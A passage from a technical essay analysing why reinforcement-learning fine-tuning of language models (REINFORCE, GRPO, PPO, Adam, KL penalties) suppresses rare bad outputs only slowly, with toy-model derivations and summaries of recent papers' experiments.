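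A constant step size suffices because the noise in the updates shrinks as the policy becomes nearly certain, so it eventually stops pushing the policy off course. In the two-outcome model with the average reward as baseline, the change in u per step has a mean of about −2ηΔp and a standard deviation of about 2ηΔ√p. Both go to zero with p, but the standard deviation is 1/√p times the size of the mean, or a thousand times larger when p is one in a million. The theorem guarantees that the policy eventually converges, but it gives little information about how much a run of fixed length will suppress the bad output.

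The abstract of the 2023 paper also states that under sampled updates, no output's probability decays faster than 1/t. To see why, suppose that training uses no baseline and, in the most favourable case, draws the good output, with reward R, at every step. Each draw raises the good output's logit by ηRp and lowers the bad output's logit by the same amount, so u falls by 2ηRp and 1/p grows by about 2ηR. After many steps, p is therefore about 1/(2ηRt).

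The probabilities of drawing the bad output then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that grows without limit. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the bad output must therefore keep appearing however long training continues. The table shows the same behaviour in its constant last column, where each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds roughly 115 bad outputs.

*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant step size. It also proves that at least two outputs keep appearing forever, which is a weaker claim about sampling than the one in the earlier abstract. In the two-outcome model, these must be the good and the bad output. With more than two possible outputs, a particular bad output may stop appearing after finitely many draws.

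The paper also reports simulations with four outputs whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The earlier theory allowed step sizes of up to about 0.00007 for this problem. The simulations used step sizes of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, with ten runs of a million steps at each. Every run converged at step sizes of 1 and 10, and the shortfall shrank roughly as 1/t. After a million steps, one run at 100 and three runs at 1,000 were still stuck near an inferior output.

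The successful runs at the largest step size ended with shortfalls of around e⁻²⁰⁰, far below what a 1/t rate would predict after a million steps. This doesn't contradict the theory, which describes the long-run rate. A single very large update can push a probability far below the 1/t line, where it then barely changes because the gradient is close to zero. But using such updates to remove a bad output is risky, because they can make the best output just as improbable, as happened in the three stuck runs. In a language model with shared parameters, a step that large would presumably also damage much of the model's other behavior.

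### A trade-off between speed and safety from error

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) explains the risks of faster methods, such as the natural policy gradient. With exact gradients, this method adds η times an output's reward to that output's logit, without multiplying by the output's probability. In the two-outcome model, u would then fall by ηΔ at every step regardless of p, and p would fall exponentially.

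With sampling, the method has to estimate every output's reward from the one output it drew. It divides the observed reward by that output's probability and counts every other reward as zero. Suppose that all rewards are positive, that the policy gives 90% to one output and 10% to another, and that each draw of the first output raises its logit by at least 0.5. As long as the policy keeps drawing the first output, the second output's probability falls exponentially, so the chances of drawing it add up to a finite number. The probability that the policy never draws the second output again is at least 76%. If that happens and the second output was the better one, the policy permanently favors the worse output.

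Mei and colleagues prove that this holds generally for methods that learn only from on-policy samples and have no outside information about which outputs are better. If such a method is certain to converge to the best output, it does so no faster than 1/t, and one that converges faster must have some chance of never reaching the best output. Their proofs make the simplifying assumption that rewards are noiseless.

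Lowering an output's probability slowly has a benefit, because the policy keeps sampling the output and training can correct the policy if early samples were misleading. This helps when a model is learning to solve problems and a correct approach looks poor at first. It helps much less when developers already know that an output is harmful, since they have no reason to keep testing it. The theorem also doesn't apply if they can use knowledge from outside the policy's own samples.

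The softmax is partly responsible for how quickly the signal fades. An escort transform replaces it with a rule that makes an output's probability proportional to a power of its parameter instead of an exponential. If the power is 2, the expected push on a parameter includes a factor equal to the square root of the output's probability. For an output with a probability of one in 10,000, that factor is one in 100. According to Mei and colleagues, the escort transform improves the constants in the convergence rate and helps training leave plateaus sooner. But language models come with a softmax at the output, so this is more useful for understanding the problem than for fixing an existing model.

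### When the bad output is nearly certain

The product p(1 − p) is just as small when p is close to 1. If the policy produces the good output only once in a million draws, the expected gradient is a millionth of the reward gap, even though the policy is almost always wrong. With Δ = 1, lowering the probability of the bad output to 50% takes about 54 units of training time when it starts at 99%, 506 units when it starts at 99.9%, and 500,000 units when it starts at 99.9999%.

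Training reduces an entrenched bad output slowly at first and then faster, whereas it reduces a rare one quickly at first and then more slowly. Bringing the entrenched output from 99.9% down to 50% takes 506 units, of which 452 are spent raising the good output from 0.1% to 1%. The behaviour therefore barely seems to change for a long time, and then it changes quickly.

Mei and colleagues (2020) give an example with three outputs, which earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In both runs, the worst output starts with a probability of 94%. When the best output starts at 5% and the middle one at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If those two probabilities are swapped, training first moves towards the middle output and takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it, even with exact gradients.

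In the sampled setting, Mei and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that such a plateau can last for a time inversely proportional to the best output's initial probability. In their simulations with ten outputs, subtracting the average reward made learning from a poor start slower than using no baseline. The policy sampled an inferior output most of the time, so the baseline settled near that output's reward. On the rare occasions when the best output was sampled, the update raised its probability only slightly.

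Training can take far longer in tasks with many successive decisions. According to *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), the time that softmax policy gradients need in such tasks can grow exponentially or faster, because the probability of the optimal action gets too close to zero. Language-model training usually treats the whole answer as one action, so this result does not apply, but the plateaus still occur.

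### Prompts on which every answer scores the same

A language model seldom gives one answer with near certainty. More often it has thousands of plausible answers to a prompt, and on some prompts nearly all of them are equally bad. Razin and colleagues show that the expected gradient vanishes in this case too. They consider the reward's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores of the model's own answers to one prompt differ from each other. Their theorem, for rewards between −1 and 1, is

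length of the expected gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

Here L is the number of tokens in the output, and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The average reward doesn't appear in the bound. If all answers to a prompt score −0.8, the expected gradient is zero, as it would be if they all scored 0.8.

In the two-outcome model, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). With Δ = 1 and p = 0.000001, it is 0.001, and its 2/3 power is 0.01. The actual gradient on each logit is 0.000001, so the theorem's bound is far from tight here. The theorem shows that the gradient must vanish for any network and any set of rewards, but the gradient may vanish much faster than the bound. Razin and colleagues prove a similar bound for PPO.

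They then looked for this problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts on which the untrained model's answers earned low rewards with almost no variation. One was NarrativeQA, which asks the model to answer a question about a passage, but the model often just continued the passage. The other two were ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, and CommonGen.

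PPO changed the rewards on such prompts very little. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues calculated the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the amount by which training changed its average reward. They did the same for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct answers:

| Training | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
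| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

On NarrativeQA and ToTTo, reinforcement learning mostly affected the prompts with varied rewards, while supervised fine-tuning affected the prompts much more evenly. By contrast, most prompts with little variation in reward in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, already had high rewards, so neither method had much left to change.

These correlations could also have arisen because the model never sampled a good answer, whatever the size of the expected gradient. To separate the two explanations, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each input. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was one the model had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed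 to learn these labels in a reasonable time, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. The result held for handwritten digits, photographs and pairs of sentences.

They also proved bounds on the training time of both methods for a simplified linear model. Reinforcement learning needs time at least on the order of 1/(standard deviation)², while supervised fine-tuning needs at most on the order of the logarithm of 1/(standard deviation). In the two-outcome model, when the good output starts at a probability of one in a million, reinforcement learning takes 500,000 units of training time to raise it to one half, while imitating the good output takes about 7.

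### A little supervised training first

The usual adjustments did not help in experiments by Razin and colleagues. With default settings, PPO reached a training reward of 0.101 on NarrativeQA. They tried three larger step sizes, three higher sampling temperatures (which make improbable tokens more likely) and three entropy bonus strengths, and all nine runs ended below 0.101. A larger step size magnifies the whole batch's gradient, so the prompts with varied rewards still dominate it. A higher temperature or an entropy bonus makes the model's answers more varied, but there are so many possible answers that the added variety rarely produces good ones.

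Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the reward to 0.537. With correct answers for only 1% of the prompts and 40% of the usual fine-tuning steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. The short phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no variation in reward, which supports the explanation that it works by giving PPO outputs with different rewards to compare. Razin and colleagues note that they used small to moderate-sized models and no reward learned from human feedback, so the figures may not carry over to current systems.

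### Entrenched and rare bad behaviour

The most recent result covers p near both 0 and 1. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts all outputs into successes, errors, and safe fallbacks, such as admitting that the problem is too hard. It proves that if the gradients of the logits are bounded, then as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the length of the expected gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two. Unlike the 2/3-power bound, this bound shrinks at the same rate as p(1 − p), and it applies to whole classes of outputs in a network with shared parameters. For example, if all but a millionth of the outputs are successes, the length of the expected gradient is at most a constant times one millionth.

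Arora and colleagues are concerned with models that get stuck in the fallback. In one experiment, a small network could earn a reward of 1 by finding its way through a maze, or 0.4 by retreating to a safe square that was easy to reach. Under GRPO and RLOO, the network soon retreated every time. Arora and colleagues therefore replace the average reward with a weighted sum of the log-probability of success and the log-probability of avoiding an error. Differentiating a log-probability divides the probability's gradient by the probability itself, which cancels the small factor that shrinks the gradient when success is rare.

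On the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, the guarantee that the gradient persists holds only for the exact gradient. The algorithm estimates the gradient from groups of samples, and a group with no successes contributes nothing to the success term. If the probability of success is one in a million, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 samples contains a success.

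The two-outcome model shows why neither this objective nor supervised fine-tuning would do the same for a *rare* bad output. Both then amount to raising log(1 − p), the log-probability of the good output. Its derivative is −p with respect to the bad logit and +p with respect to the good one, so the log-odds fall at a rate of 2p instead of 2Δp(1 − p). With Δ = 1, the rates compare as follows:

| Bad probability | Maximising the average reward | Raising the log-probability of the good output |
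|---|---|---|
| 99.9999% | 0.000002 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001% | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |

The logarithm makes training a million times faster when the bad output is nearly certain, but makes no difference when that output is rare. With or without the logarithm, reducing the bad output's probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about 450 units of training time. A model that already gives a good answer 999,999 times in a million learns almost nothing from an example of one, though a model that almost never gives one would learn a great deal. This limit applies to showing the model more of what it already does, and examples of the bad output itself could still provide a strong training signal.

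Entrenched failures are also much easier to notice than rare ones. If a model nearly always fails on a prompt, ten samples are enough to reveal the low average reward, whereas rare failures barely lower the average. When Razin and colleagues compared datasets by how many low-variation prompts they contained, they left out every prompt with an average reward above 0.9, reasoning that a small gradient does no harm where the reward is already high. That is reasonable if the aim is a high average reward, but it excludes the prompts that matter to a developer who wants to eliminate a rare but dangerous output.

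## Do PPO, GRPO, Adam or a KL penalty change the picture?

The 1/t law describes plain REINFORCE with the average reward as baseline. In practice, developers mostly use GRPO or PPO, with an optimiser such as Adam to set the size of each parameter change, and often add a KL penalty. In theory, with infinitely large groups or exact gradients, all of these except PPO's clipping can make the probability p of a rare bad output fall faster than 1/t. With groups of realistic size, the expected push on that output stays proportional to p, and a KL penalty also keeps p above a minimum value.

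### GRPO with an infinitely large group

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in the two-outcome model is Δ√(p(1 − p)) for an infinitely large group. The advantages are then

bad output: −(1 − p)Δ / (Δ√(p(1 − p))) = −√((1 − p)/p)

good output: pΔ / (Δ√(p(1 − p))) = √(p/(1 − p))

The penalty grows as the bad output gets rarer, from −9.95 at a probability of 1% to −1,000 at one in a million. This partly makes up for the falling number of bad samples. The log-odds u now fall at a rate of 2√(p(1 − p)) instead of 2Δp(1 − p), so for small p

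dp/ds ≈ −2p^(3/2), and hence 1/√p ≈ 1/√p₀ + s

After long training, p therefore falls as 1/s² rather than 1/s. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% takes about 22 units of training time, compared with 452 without normalisation when Δ = 1. The next tenfold reduction takes 68 units instead of 4,502. Each tenfold reduction still takes longer than the one before, but only by a factor of about 3.2.

### GRPO with a group of sixteen

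In a real group of 16, the share of failures is either zero or at least 1/16, so the penalty on a failure can't keep growing as p shrinks. With one failure among G outputs, the formulas give the failure an advantage of −√(G − 1) and each good output 1/√(G − 1). For G = 16 these are −3.87 and 0.26, however small p is. The reward gap cancels too. If fifteen outputs score 1, the sixteenth gets an advantage of −3.87 whether it scores 0 or −100. If the group contains no failure, all rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the group causes no update.

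At p = 0.1%, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The other 98.4% of groups contribute nothing. Averaged over its group, a lone failure lowers u by 2η√(G − 1)/G. For small p, such a group turns up with probability Gp, so the expected change in u per step is

−Gp × 2η√(G − 1)/G = −2ηp√(G − 1)

The table shows how fast u falls per unit of training time, with Δ = 1 for the version without normalisation:

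| Bad probability | No normalisation | GRPO, group of 16 | GRPO, infinite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.0020 | 0.0077 | 0.063 |
| 0.01% | 0.00020 | 0.00077 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0000020 | 0.0000077 | 0.0020 |

When p is 10%, a group of 16 does almost as well as an infinite one. Once p is far below 1/16, the signal shrinks in proportion to p, as it does without normalisation, but is about √G times stronger. A larger step size would have much the same effect, except that GRPO normalises each prompt separately. In a group with eight successes and eight failures, normalisation doubles the advantages from ±0.5 to ±1, while it multiplies a lone failure's advantage by about four. Normalisation therefore amplifies the signal from prompts with rare failures about twice as much as the signal from prompts with mixed results.

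In GRPO, a group without failures produces no update only if all its answers get the same score, as they would from a grader that returns 0 or 1. A reward model will give sixteen harmless answers slightly different scores. GRPO divides these small differences by their standard deviation, which is also small, so the update is full-sized even though it may reflect only differences in wording.

### Measurements of the shrinking advantages

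Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, observed this pattern while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on competition mathematics. They fixed 100 validation questions at each of five difficulty levels and sampled 20 answers per question at several points in training. As accuracy rose, most advantages shrank towards zero, while the increasingly rare wrong answers had large negative advantages. By their formula, these advantages go to minus infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, but with groups of size G they cannot fall below −√(G − 1).

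The gradients from individual answers shrank as well. Over 240 training steps, their average size fell from 5.3 to 2.3 on the easiest questions, and the largest fell from 1,723 to 21. The model's average confidence in the tokens it produced rose over the same period, from 0.69 to 0.86 on the hardest questions, and it rose for wrong answers too. This may further weaken the penalties, which barely affect tokens the model is nearly certain of.

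Zhou and colleagues respond by giving less weight to questions that the model has nearly solved and sampling more from those where it still has much to learn. This is a sensible use of computing time for raising accuracy, but it makes rare failures harder to suppress, because the prompts that produce them are the ones that get less weight.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with groups of four answers. Of the 800 groups logged in one run, 69.25% gave no gradient, because their answers were either all wrong (54.75% of the 800) or all right (14.5%). Most of the groups without a gradient therefore resulted from the model rarely succeeding. In safety training, where bad outputs are rare, nearly all groups would contain only good outputs and so give no gradient.

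The paper also proves that calculating the share of uniform groups from the average success rate gives an underestimate. For a prompt with success rate p, a group of G samples is uniform with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. This function is convex in p, so variation between prompts raises its average. With groups of two, 56% of groups would have been uniform if every prompt had the model's average success rate of 32.5%. The measured figure was 90%, because the model always failed on some prompts and always succeeded on others.

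Rare bad outputs probably cluster in the same way. Suppose p averages 0.1% over all prompts, but one prompt in a hundred has p = 10% and the rest have p = 0. Then only 0.8% of groups of 16 contain a failure, compared with 1.6% if every prompt had p = 0.1%. Those few prompts get a strong signal, so clustering helps suppress the bad output on them, provided the training set includes them.

### Proposals for groups without failures

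Nie and colleagues replace the group average with a fixed reference. Every right answer gets an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, so a group whose answers are all right or all wrong still causes an update. With groups of four, this "Sign" advantage reached 73.8% on GSM8K, averaged over seven runs, while normalised group averages reached 28.4% and the untrained model 25.5%. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, with Sign at 85.8% and normalised group averages at 81.7%. On MATH-500, a harder test, Sign did worse than normalised group averages with groups of eight, scoring 29.3% against 32.3% over three runs.

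The large gap at group size four probably overstates how much mathematics the model learns from the method. In a separate test on 200 GSM8K questions, with random sampling and up to 512 tokens per answer, the untrained model already got 81.4% right, compared with 85.3% after training with group averages and 93.2% after training with Sign. So much of the rise from 25.5% may come from learning to give a complete answer in the expected format.

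Sign doesn't restore the signal for a rare failure. In the two-outcome model, it lowers u at a rate of 4p(1 − p). When p is one in a million, that rate is 0.000004, about half the rate of GRPO with a group of 16. Groups with only good outputs do cause updates, but each update reinforces outputs that already have nearly all the probability, so it takes almost none from the bad one. When there are many different good answers, these updates also bring back the noise of training without a baseline.

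Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, compared a wider range of remedies. They kept only those MATH problems for which a model's eight sampled answers were all correct, about 4,300 in total, and trained on these alone. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning and instruction following:

| Training on solved problems | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
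|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| Reward-model score added to the reward | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| Three imaginary zero rewards per group | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Correct solutions with a false final answer | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| Two complete wrong solutions per group | 31.53 | 41.22 |

The best method prompts the model to write wrong solutions and puts two of them into each group of eight. It beat ordinary GRPO by a relative 9.0% on the smaller model and 6.4% on the larger. The rows above it show that the content of the negative examples matters. Adding imaginary zero rewards makes all the correct answers' advantages positive but gives the model no example of a mistake, and it hurt the larger model. Replacing only the final answer with a wrong one penalises correct reasoning, and it hurt both models.

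Ordinary GRPO still improved the larger model by three points, although the model had already solved each of these problems eight times out of eight. Eight correct answers are weak evidence that failures are rare, because a problem with a failure probability of 8% would pass the filter about half the time. Later groups therefore presumably contained some natural failures. None of these benchmarks measures how improbable a particular failure became. The requested mistakes also come from a different prompt, so penalising them suppresses the model's unprompted mistakes only if the two kinds are similar enough.

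A larger weight on rare events also magnifies scoring errors. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about successes. A lone correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 even if the model guessed it, and a guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. The same formula gives −3.87 to a lone failure, even if the grader marked it wrong by mistake. If a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 samples, and the grader wrongly rejects one harmless answer in 1,000, about ten out of eleven penalised answers are harmless.

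Wang and colleagues propose giving each correct answer a constant advantage c and each wrong one −c multiplied by the ratio of correct to wrong answers in the group. A lone failure among 16 answers would get −15c. A small Qwen model trained with their method averaged 36.61 on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.24 with GRPO. For rare failures, the method would multiply the signal by roughly G instead of √G, but the signal would still be proportional to p, and the grader's false alarms would get even more weight.

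### PPO

PPO maximises the following quantity for each sampled token, where ρ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces values of ρ below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with those limits. For a bad token with A = −1 and ε = 0.2, the expression equals −ρ at ρ = 1, so lowering the token's probability increases the expression. At ρ = 0.7, the expression is the smaller of −0.7 and −0.8, which is −0.8. This value no longer depends on ρ, so the gradient is zero and the push stops. If other updates have raised the token's probability so that ρ = 1.5, the expression is −1.5, and the push continues at full strength.

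One batch can therefore cut the probability of a sampled bad token by about a fifth before the incentive to reduce it further disappears. A tenfold reduction needs at least eleven such batches. The probability of a whole answer can fall faster, because language-model trainers usually apply the limit to each token separately. If ten tokens of an answer each lose a fifth of their probability, the answer's probability falls by almost 90%.

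The limit applies only after the first update from a batch, when ρ has moved away from 1. Wang and colleagues point out that clipping bounds this ratio, not the advantage, so a penalty of −3.87 enters the first update in full. Zhao and colleagues, like many others, make only one update per batch, and they note that PPO is then equivalent to an older method without clipping.

None of this helps when the batch contains no bad output. PPO's objective then has no term for such an output, and clipping doesn't limit how far other updates move the output's probability in either direction. Razin and colleagues show that PPO's expected gradient differs from the ordinary one by at most 12Lγ/ε times the distance between the current policy and the one that produced the batch, where L is again the output length and γ the parameters' influence on the logits. This distance is zero at the start of each round,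 so PPO starts with the same vanishing gradient.

Zhao and colleagues observed the resulting stall when they trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with rewards from a toxicity classifier. Outputs had at most two tokens, and any output containing a token from a list of mostly swear words counted as bad. Because the outputs were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad outputs instead of estimating it. Both PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first, then hardly any further.

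Clipping stops increases in probability as well as decreases, and on a logarithmic scale the lower limit is slightly further away than the upper one (0.22 against 0.18). This counts against Zhou and colleagues' argument that clipping also biases training towards raising probabilities because decreases stop at the lower limit. A small asymmetry remains because ρ multiplies the gradient, which grows to 1.2 times its original strength as a probability rises and weakens to 0.8 times as it falls.

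### Adam

Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2015, keeps two running averages for every parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

η × m / (√v + a tiny constant)

If all gradients become a thousand times smaller, m and √v both shrink by that factor, and Adam's step stays about the same size. This solves the vanishing gradient problem in one special case, when training uses a single prompt and exact gradients. Both logits then move by about η per step, so u falls by about 2η however small p is, and p falls exponentially. With η = 0.01, each tenfold reduction in p takes about 115 steps, until the gradient gets as small as the constant in Adam's denominator, typically 10⁻⁸.

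A normal batch mixes many prompts, and Adam rescales their combined gradient, so a prompt whose reward varies little still contributes a negligible share, as Razin and colleagues point out. Suppose a batch has 63 prompts on which the bad probability is 20% and one on which it is one in a million. With Δ = 1, the expected gradient on the bad logit is 0.16 for each of the 63 prompts and 0.000001 for the last. If all the prompts push a shared parameter in the same direction, the last one contributes about a ten-millionth of the total gradient. Adam multiplies the total by one number per parameter, which leaves that share unchanged. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their PPO runs, and prompts with little reward variation barely improved.

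That tiny share is an average over many batches. In the rare batch that contains the failure, the failure's gradient is as large as that of any other penalised output, but Adam does not make such batches more frequent.

The same is true of a single prompt when training relies on samples. With GRPO and a 0-or-1 grader, the gradient is zero until a group contains a failure. If failures are many thousands of steps apart, v decays almost to zero before the next one. With the common settings, in which m keeps 90% of its value per step and v keeps 99.9%, an isolated gradient moves each logit by about 3.2η immediately and about 32η in total over the following steps. The size of the gradient cancels out, so the factor √(G − 1) from GRPO's normalisation makes no difference. Each group with a failure lowers u by about 64η, but the frequency of such groups is still proportional to p.

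### The floor under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training no longer aims to eliminate the bad output. In the two-outcome model, with p₀ and u₀ for the starting model's bad probability and log-odds, the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant,

−pΔ − τ[p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

Its derivative with respect to p is −Δ − τ(u − u₀). Setting this to zero gives u = u₀ − Δ/τ, or

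final odds = starting odds × e^(−Δ/τ)

More generally, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/τ), as Zhao and colleagues derive following a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Outputs with the same reward have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so if all bad outputs have reward R − Δ and all good ones R, the formula also holds for a behaviour that many sequences can produce.

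Zhao and colleagues used τ = 0.2 in one of their larger experiments and τ = 2 in another. They chose these relatively high values so that training would get close to its end point with limited computing power. With a starting probability of 1% and a reward gap of 2, the floor is about 5 in 10 million for τ = 0.2 and about 0.4% for τ = 2. At τ = 2, even perfect training would leave the bad output with more than a third of its starting probability. Increasing the reward gap to 10 would lower that floor to about 0.007%.

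Following the gradient of the penalised objective gives the speed of the approach. If u* stands for the log-odds at the floor,

du/ds = −2τp(1 − p)(u − u*)

Near the floor, p is almost constant at its final value p*, so the remaining distance u − u* shrinks exponentially, at a rate of about 2τp*. Regularised methods have a reputation for fast, exponential convergence, but here the rate is proportional to the floor itself. The table uses the same 1% start and reward gap of 2:

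| τ | Floor | Training time to halve the remaining distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37% | 47 |
| 1 | 0.14% | 254 |
| 0.5 | 0.019% | 3,700 |
| 0.2 | 0.000046% | 3.8 million |

With a strong KL penalty, the probability of the undesired output quickly reaches a floor that is too high to be safe. A weak penalty sets a low floor, but training is unlikely to reach it. The penalty also slows training well before the floor, because it reduces the effective reward gap from Δ to τ(u − u*). With τ = 0.2, bringing the probability down to twice the floor takes about 2 million units of training time, compared with about 270,000 without the penalty.

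It is hard to tell from the penalised reward that training is still far from the floor. Zhao and colleagues show that this reward equals a constant minus τ times the KL divergence between the current policy and the best one. For τ = 0.2, reducing p from 0.1% to the floor, a factor of about 2,000, would raise the reward by only 0.0013.

These formulas apply when the KL penalty is part of the reward. GRPO usually puts an estimate of the KL divergence directly into the training objective instead, which changes the floor. In Zhou and colleagues' gradient, the estimate adds τ(π_start/π − 1) to each sampled token's advantage before clipping. The starting model's probability is in the numerator, so this term becomes large when a token has become much rarer than it was at the start.

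*DeepSeekMath* uses a KL coefficient of τ = 0.04 and groups of 64. Suppose a single token separates the bad output from the good one. A lone failure in a group gets an advantage of −√63, or −7.94. Once the bad token is 200 times rarer than in the starting model, the KL term adds 0.04 × 199, or +7.96, which cancels the negative advantage. If the token becomes rarer still, sampling it makes it *more* probable. A bad token that starts at 1% would therefore stop becoming rarer at about 0.005%. If the KL penalty were in the reward instead, the floor for the same settings would be too low to matter.

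## Does suppression reach outputs and prompts that training never sampled?

The calculations so far mostly treat a bad output as a single sequence. Real undesired behaviours have many wordings and appear on many prompts, and training samples only a small part of these cases. Suppressing the sampled cases also suppresses some of the others, because the same parameters produce every output. The effect is stronger on cases that the network processes more like the sampled ones, and these may not be the cases a person would call similar.

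### Many wordings with separate logits

Suppose that M bad sequences share the bad probability p equally, and that every sequence has its own logit. Good output i has probability g_i. Multiplying each output's probability by its advantage gives the expected gradients:

each bad logit: −(p/M)(1 − p)Δ

good logit i: +g_i pΔ

The log-odds u of the whole behaviour change at the average rate of the bad logits minus the average rate of the good ones, with each output weighted by its probability. For small p, the bad logits contribute −pΔ/M and the good ones −pΔC, where C is the sum of g_i² over all good outputs. So

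du/ds ≈ −pΔ(1/M + C), and hence d(1/p)/ds ≈ Δ(1/M + C)

C is roughly the chance that two draws from the model give the same good output. With one bad and one good sequence, 1/M and C are both about 1, and the formula gives a rate of 2Δ, as in the two-outcome model. With M = 1,000 and C = 0.001, the rate is 0.002Δ, a thousand times slower.

For Δ = 1, reducing p from 1% to 0.1% then takes 450,000 units of training time instead of about 450. With a step size of 0.01 and one output per step, that is 45 million sampled outputs. About 115,000 of them would be bad, or 115 for each wording, so training has to suppress every wording separately.

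If some wordings are more common than others, the sum of their squared shares of p replaces 1/M. The common wordings lose probability first, so the remaining probability is spread more evenly across wordings, which slows training further.

An answer with twenty places where either of two words would do has about a million wordings, so a thousand is not many. If training had to suppress them one at a time, it would hardly make visible progress. But the penalties in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also reduced mistakes on test problems outside the training set. Shared parameters must account for most of that improvement.

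### How a penalty on one output changes another

An update on output y to prompt x moves the parameters by ηA∇log π(y|x). If the step is small, the log-probability of any other output y′ to any other prompt x′ changes by

ηA ⟨∇log π(y|x), ∇log π(y′|x′)⟩

The inner product is positive if the parameter changes that make y more probable also make y′ more probable. In that case, a penalty on y also lowers the probability of y′. If the inner product is zero, the penalty doesn't change the probability of y′, and if it is negative, the penalty makes y′ more probable.

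*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing needless refusals, splits this effect into three factors for the first token of an answer. The first is the push on the training prompt's logits. The second is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of inner products that measures how strongly the parameters link the two prompts' logits. The third is how logits turn into probabilities on the other prompt.

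*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) states as a theorem that the inner product is the same in both directions. Penalising either of two similar bad outputs, one common and one rare, therefore lowers the other's log-probability by the same amount. This helps suppress the rare output, because training samples the common one far more often.

The feature model of Shang and colleagues shows how much similarity is worth. Give every output a feature list of length 1. Let c_bad be the inner product between the features of two bad outputs, c_good the one between two good outputs, and c_mixed the one between a good and a bad output. If p and these similarities are small,

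d(1/p)/ds ≈ Δ(1/M + C + c_bad + c_good − 2c_mixed)

With the thousand wordings from above, a c_bad of 0.1 makes suppression about fifty times faster if the other two similarities are zero. But if all three are 0.1, they cancel. Similarity helps suppress bad outputs only when it comes from features that distinguish them from good ones. For example, two answers may resemble each other because both are fluent English about chemistry, but that similarity doesn't help suppress the harmful one.

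Similarity changes how fast 1/p grows, but the growth rate stays constant as long as the similarities do. The 2025 paper with the symmetry theorem cites evidence that the relative influence of examples on each other stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

Carry-over between prompts can matter more than direct suppression. Suppose a bad output has a probability of 10% on one prompt and one in a million on another, and a tenth of any fall in log-odds on the first prompt carries over to the second. Reducing the 10% to 0.1% takes about 500 units of training time and lowers the log-odds on the first prompt by 4.7. The log-odds on the second prompt therefore fall by 0.47, which cuts the probability of the bad output by 38%. Without carry-over, the same training would cut it by 0.1%. The benefit fades once the output is also rare on the first prompt. The next tenfold reduction on the first prompt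 takes 4,500 units and lowers the log-odds on the second by only 0.23.

### Shared first words

Sequences can also share their opening words, and penalising those words suppresses all of them, as in the earlier example of "Certainly". If every harmful answer to a prompt opens with "Sure" and every refusal with "I", the first token is a two-outcome problem, and 1/p grows at the full rate of 2Δ however many continuations there are.

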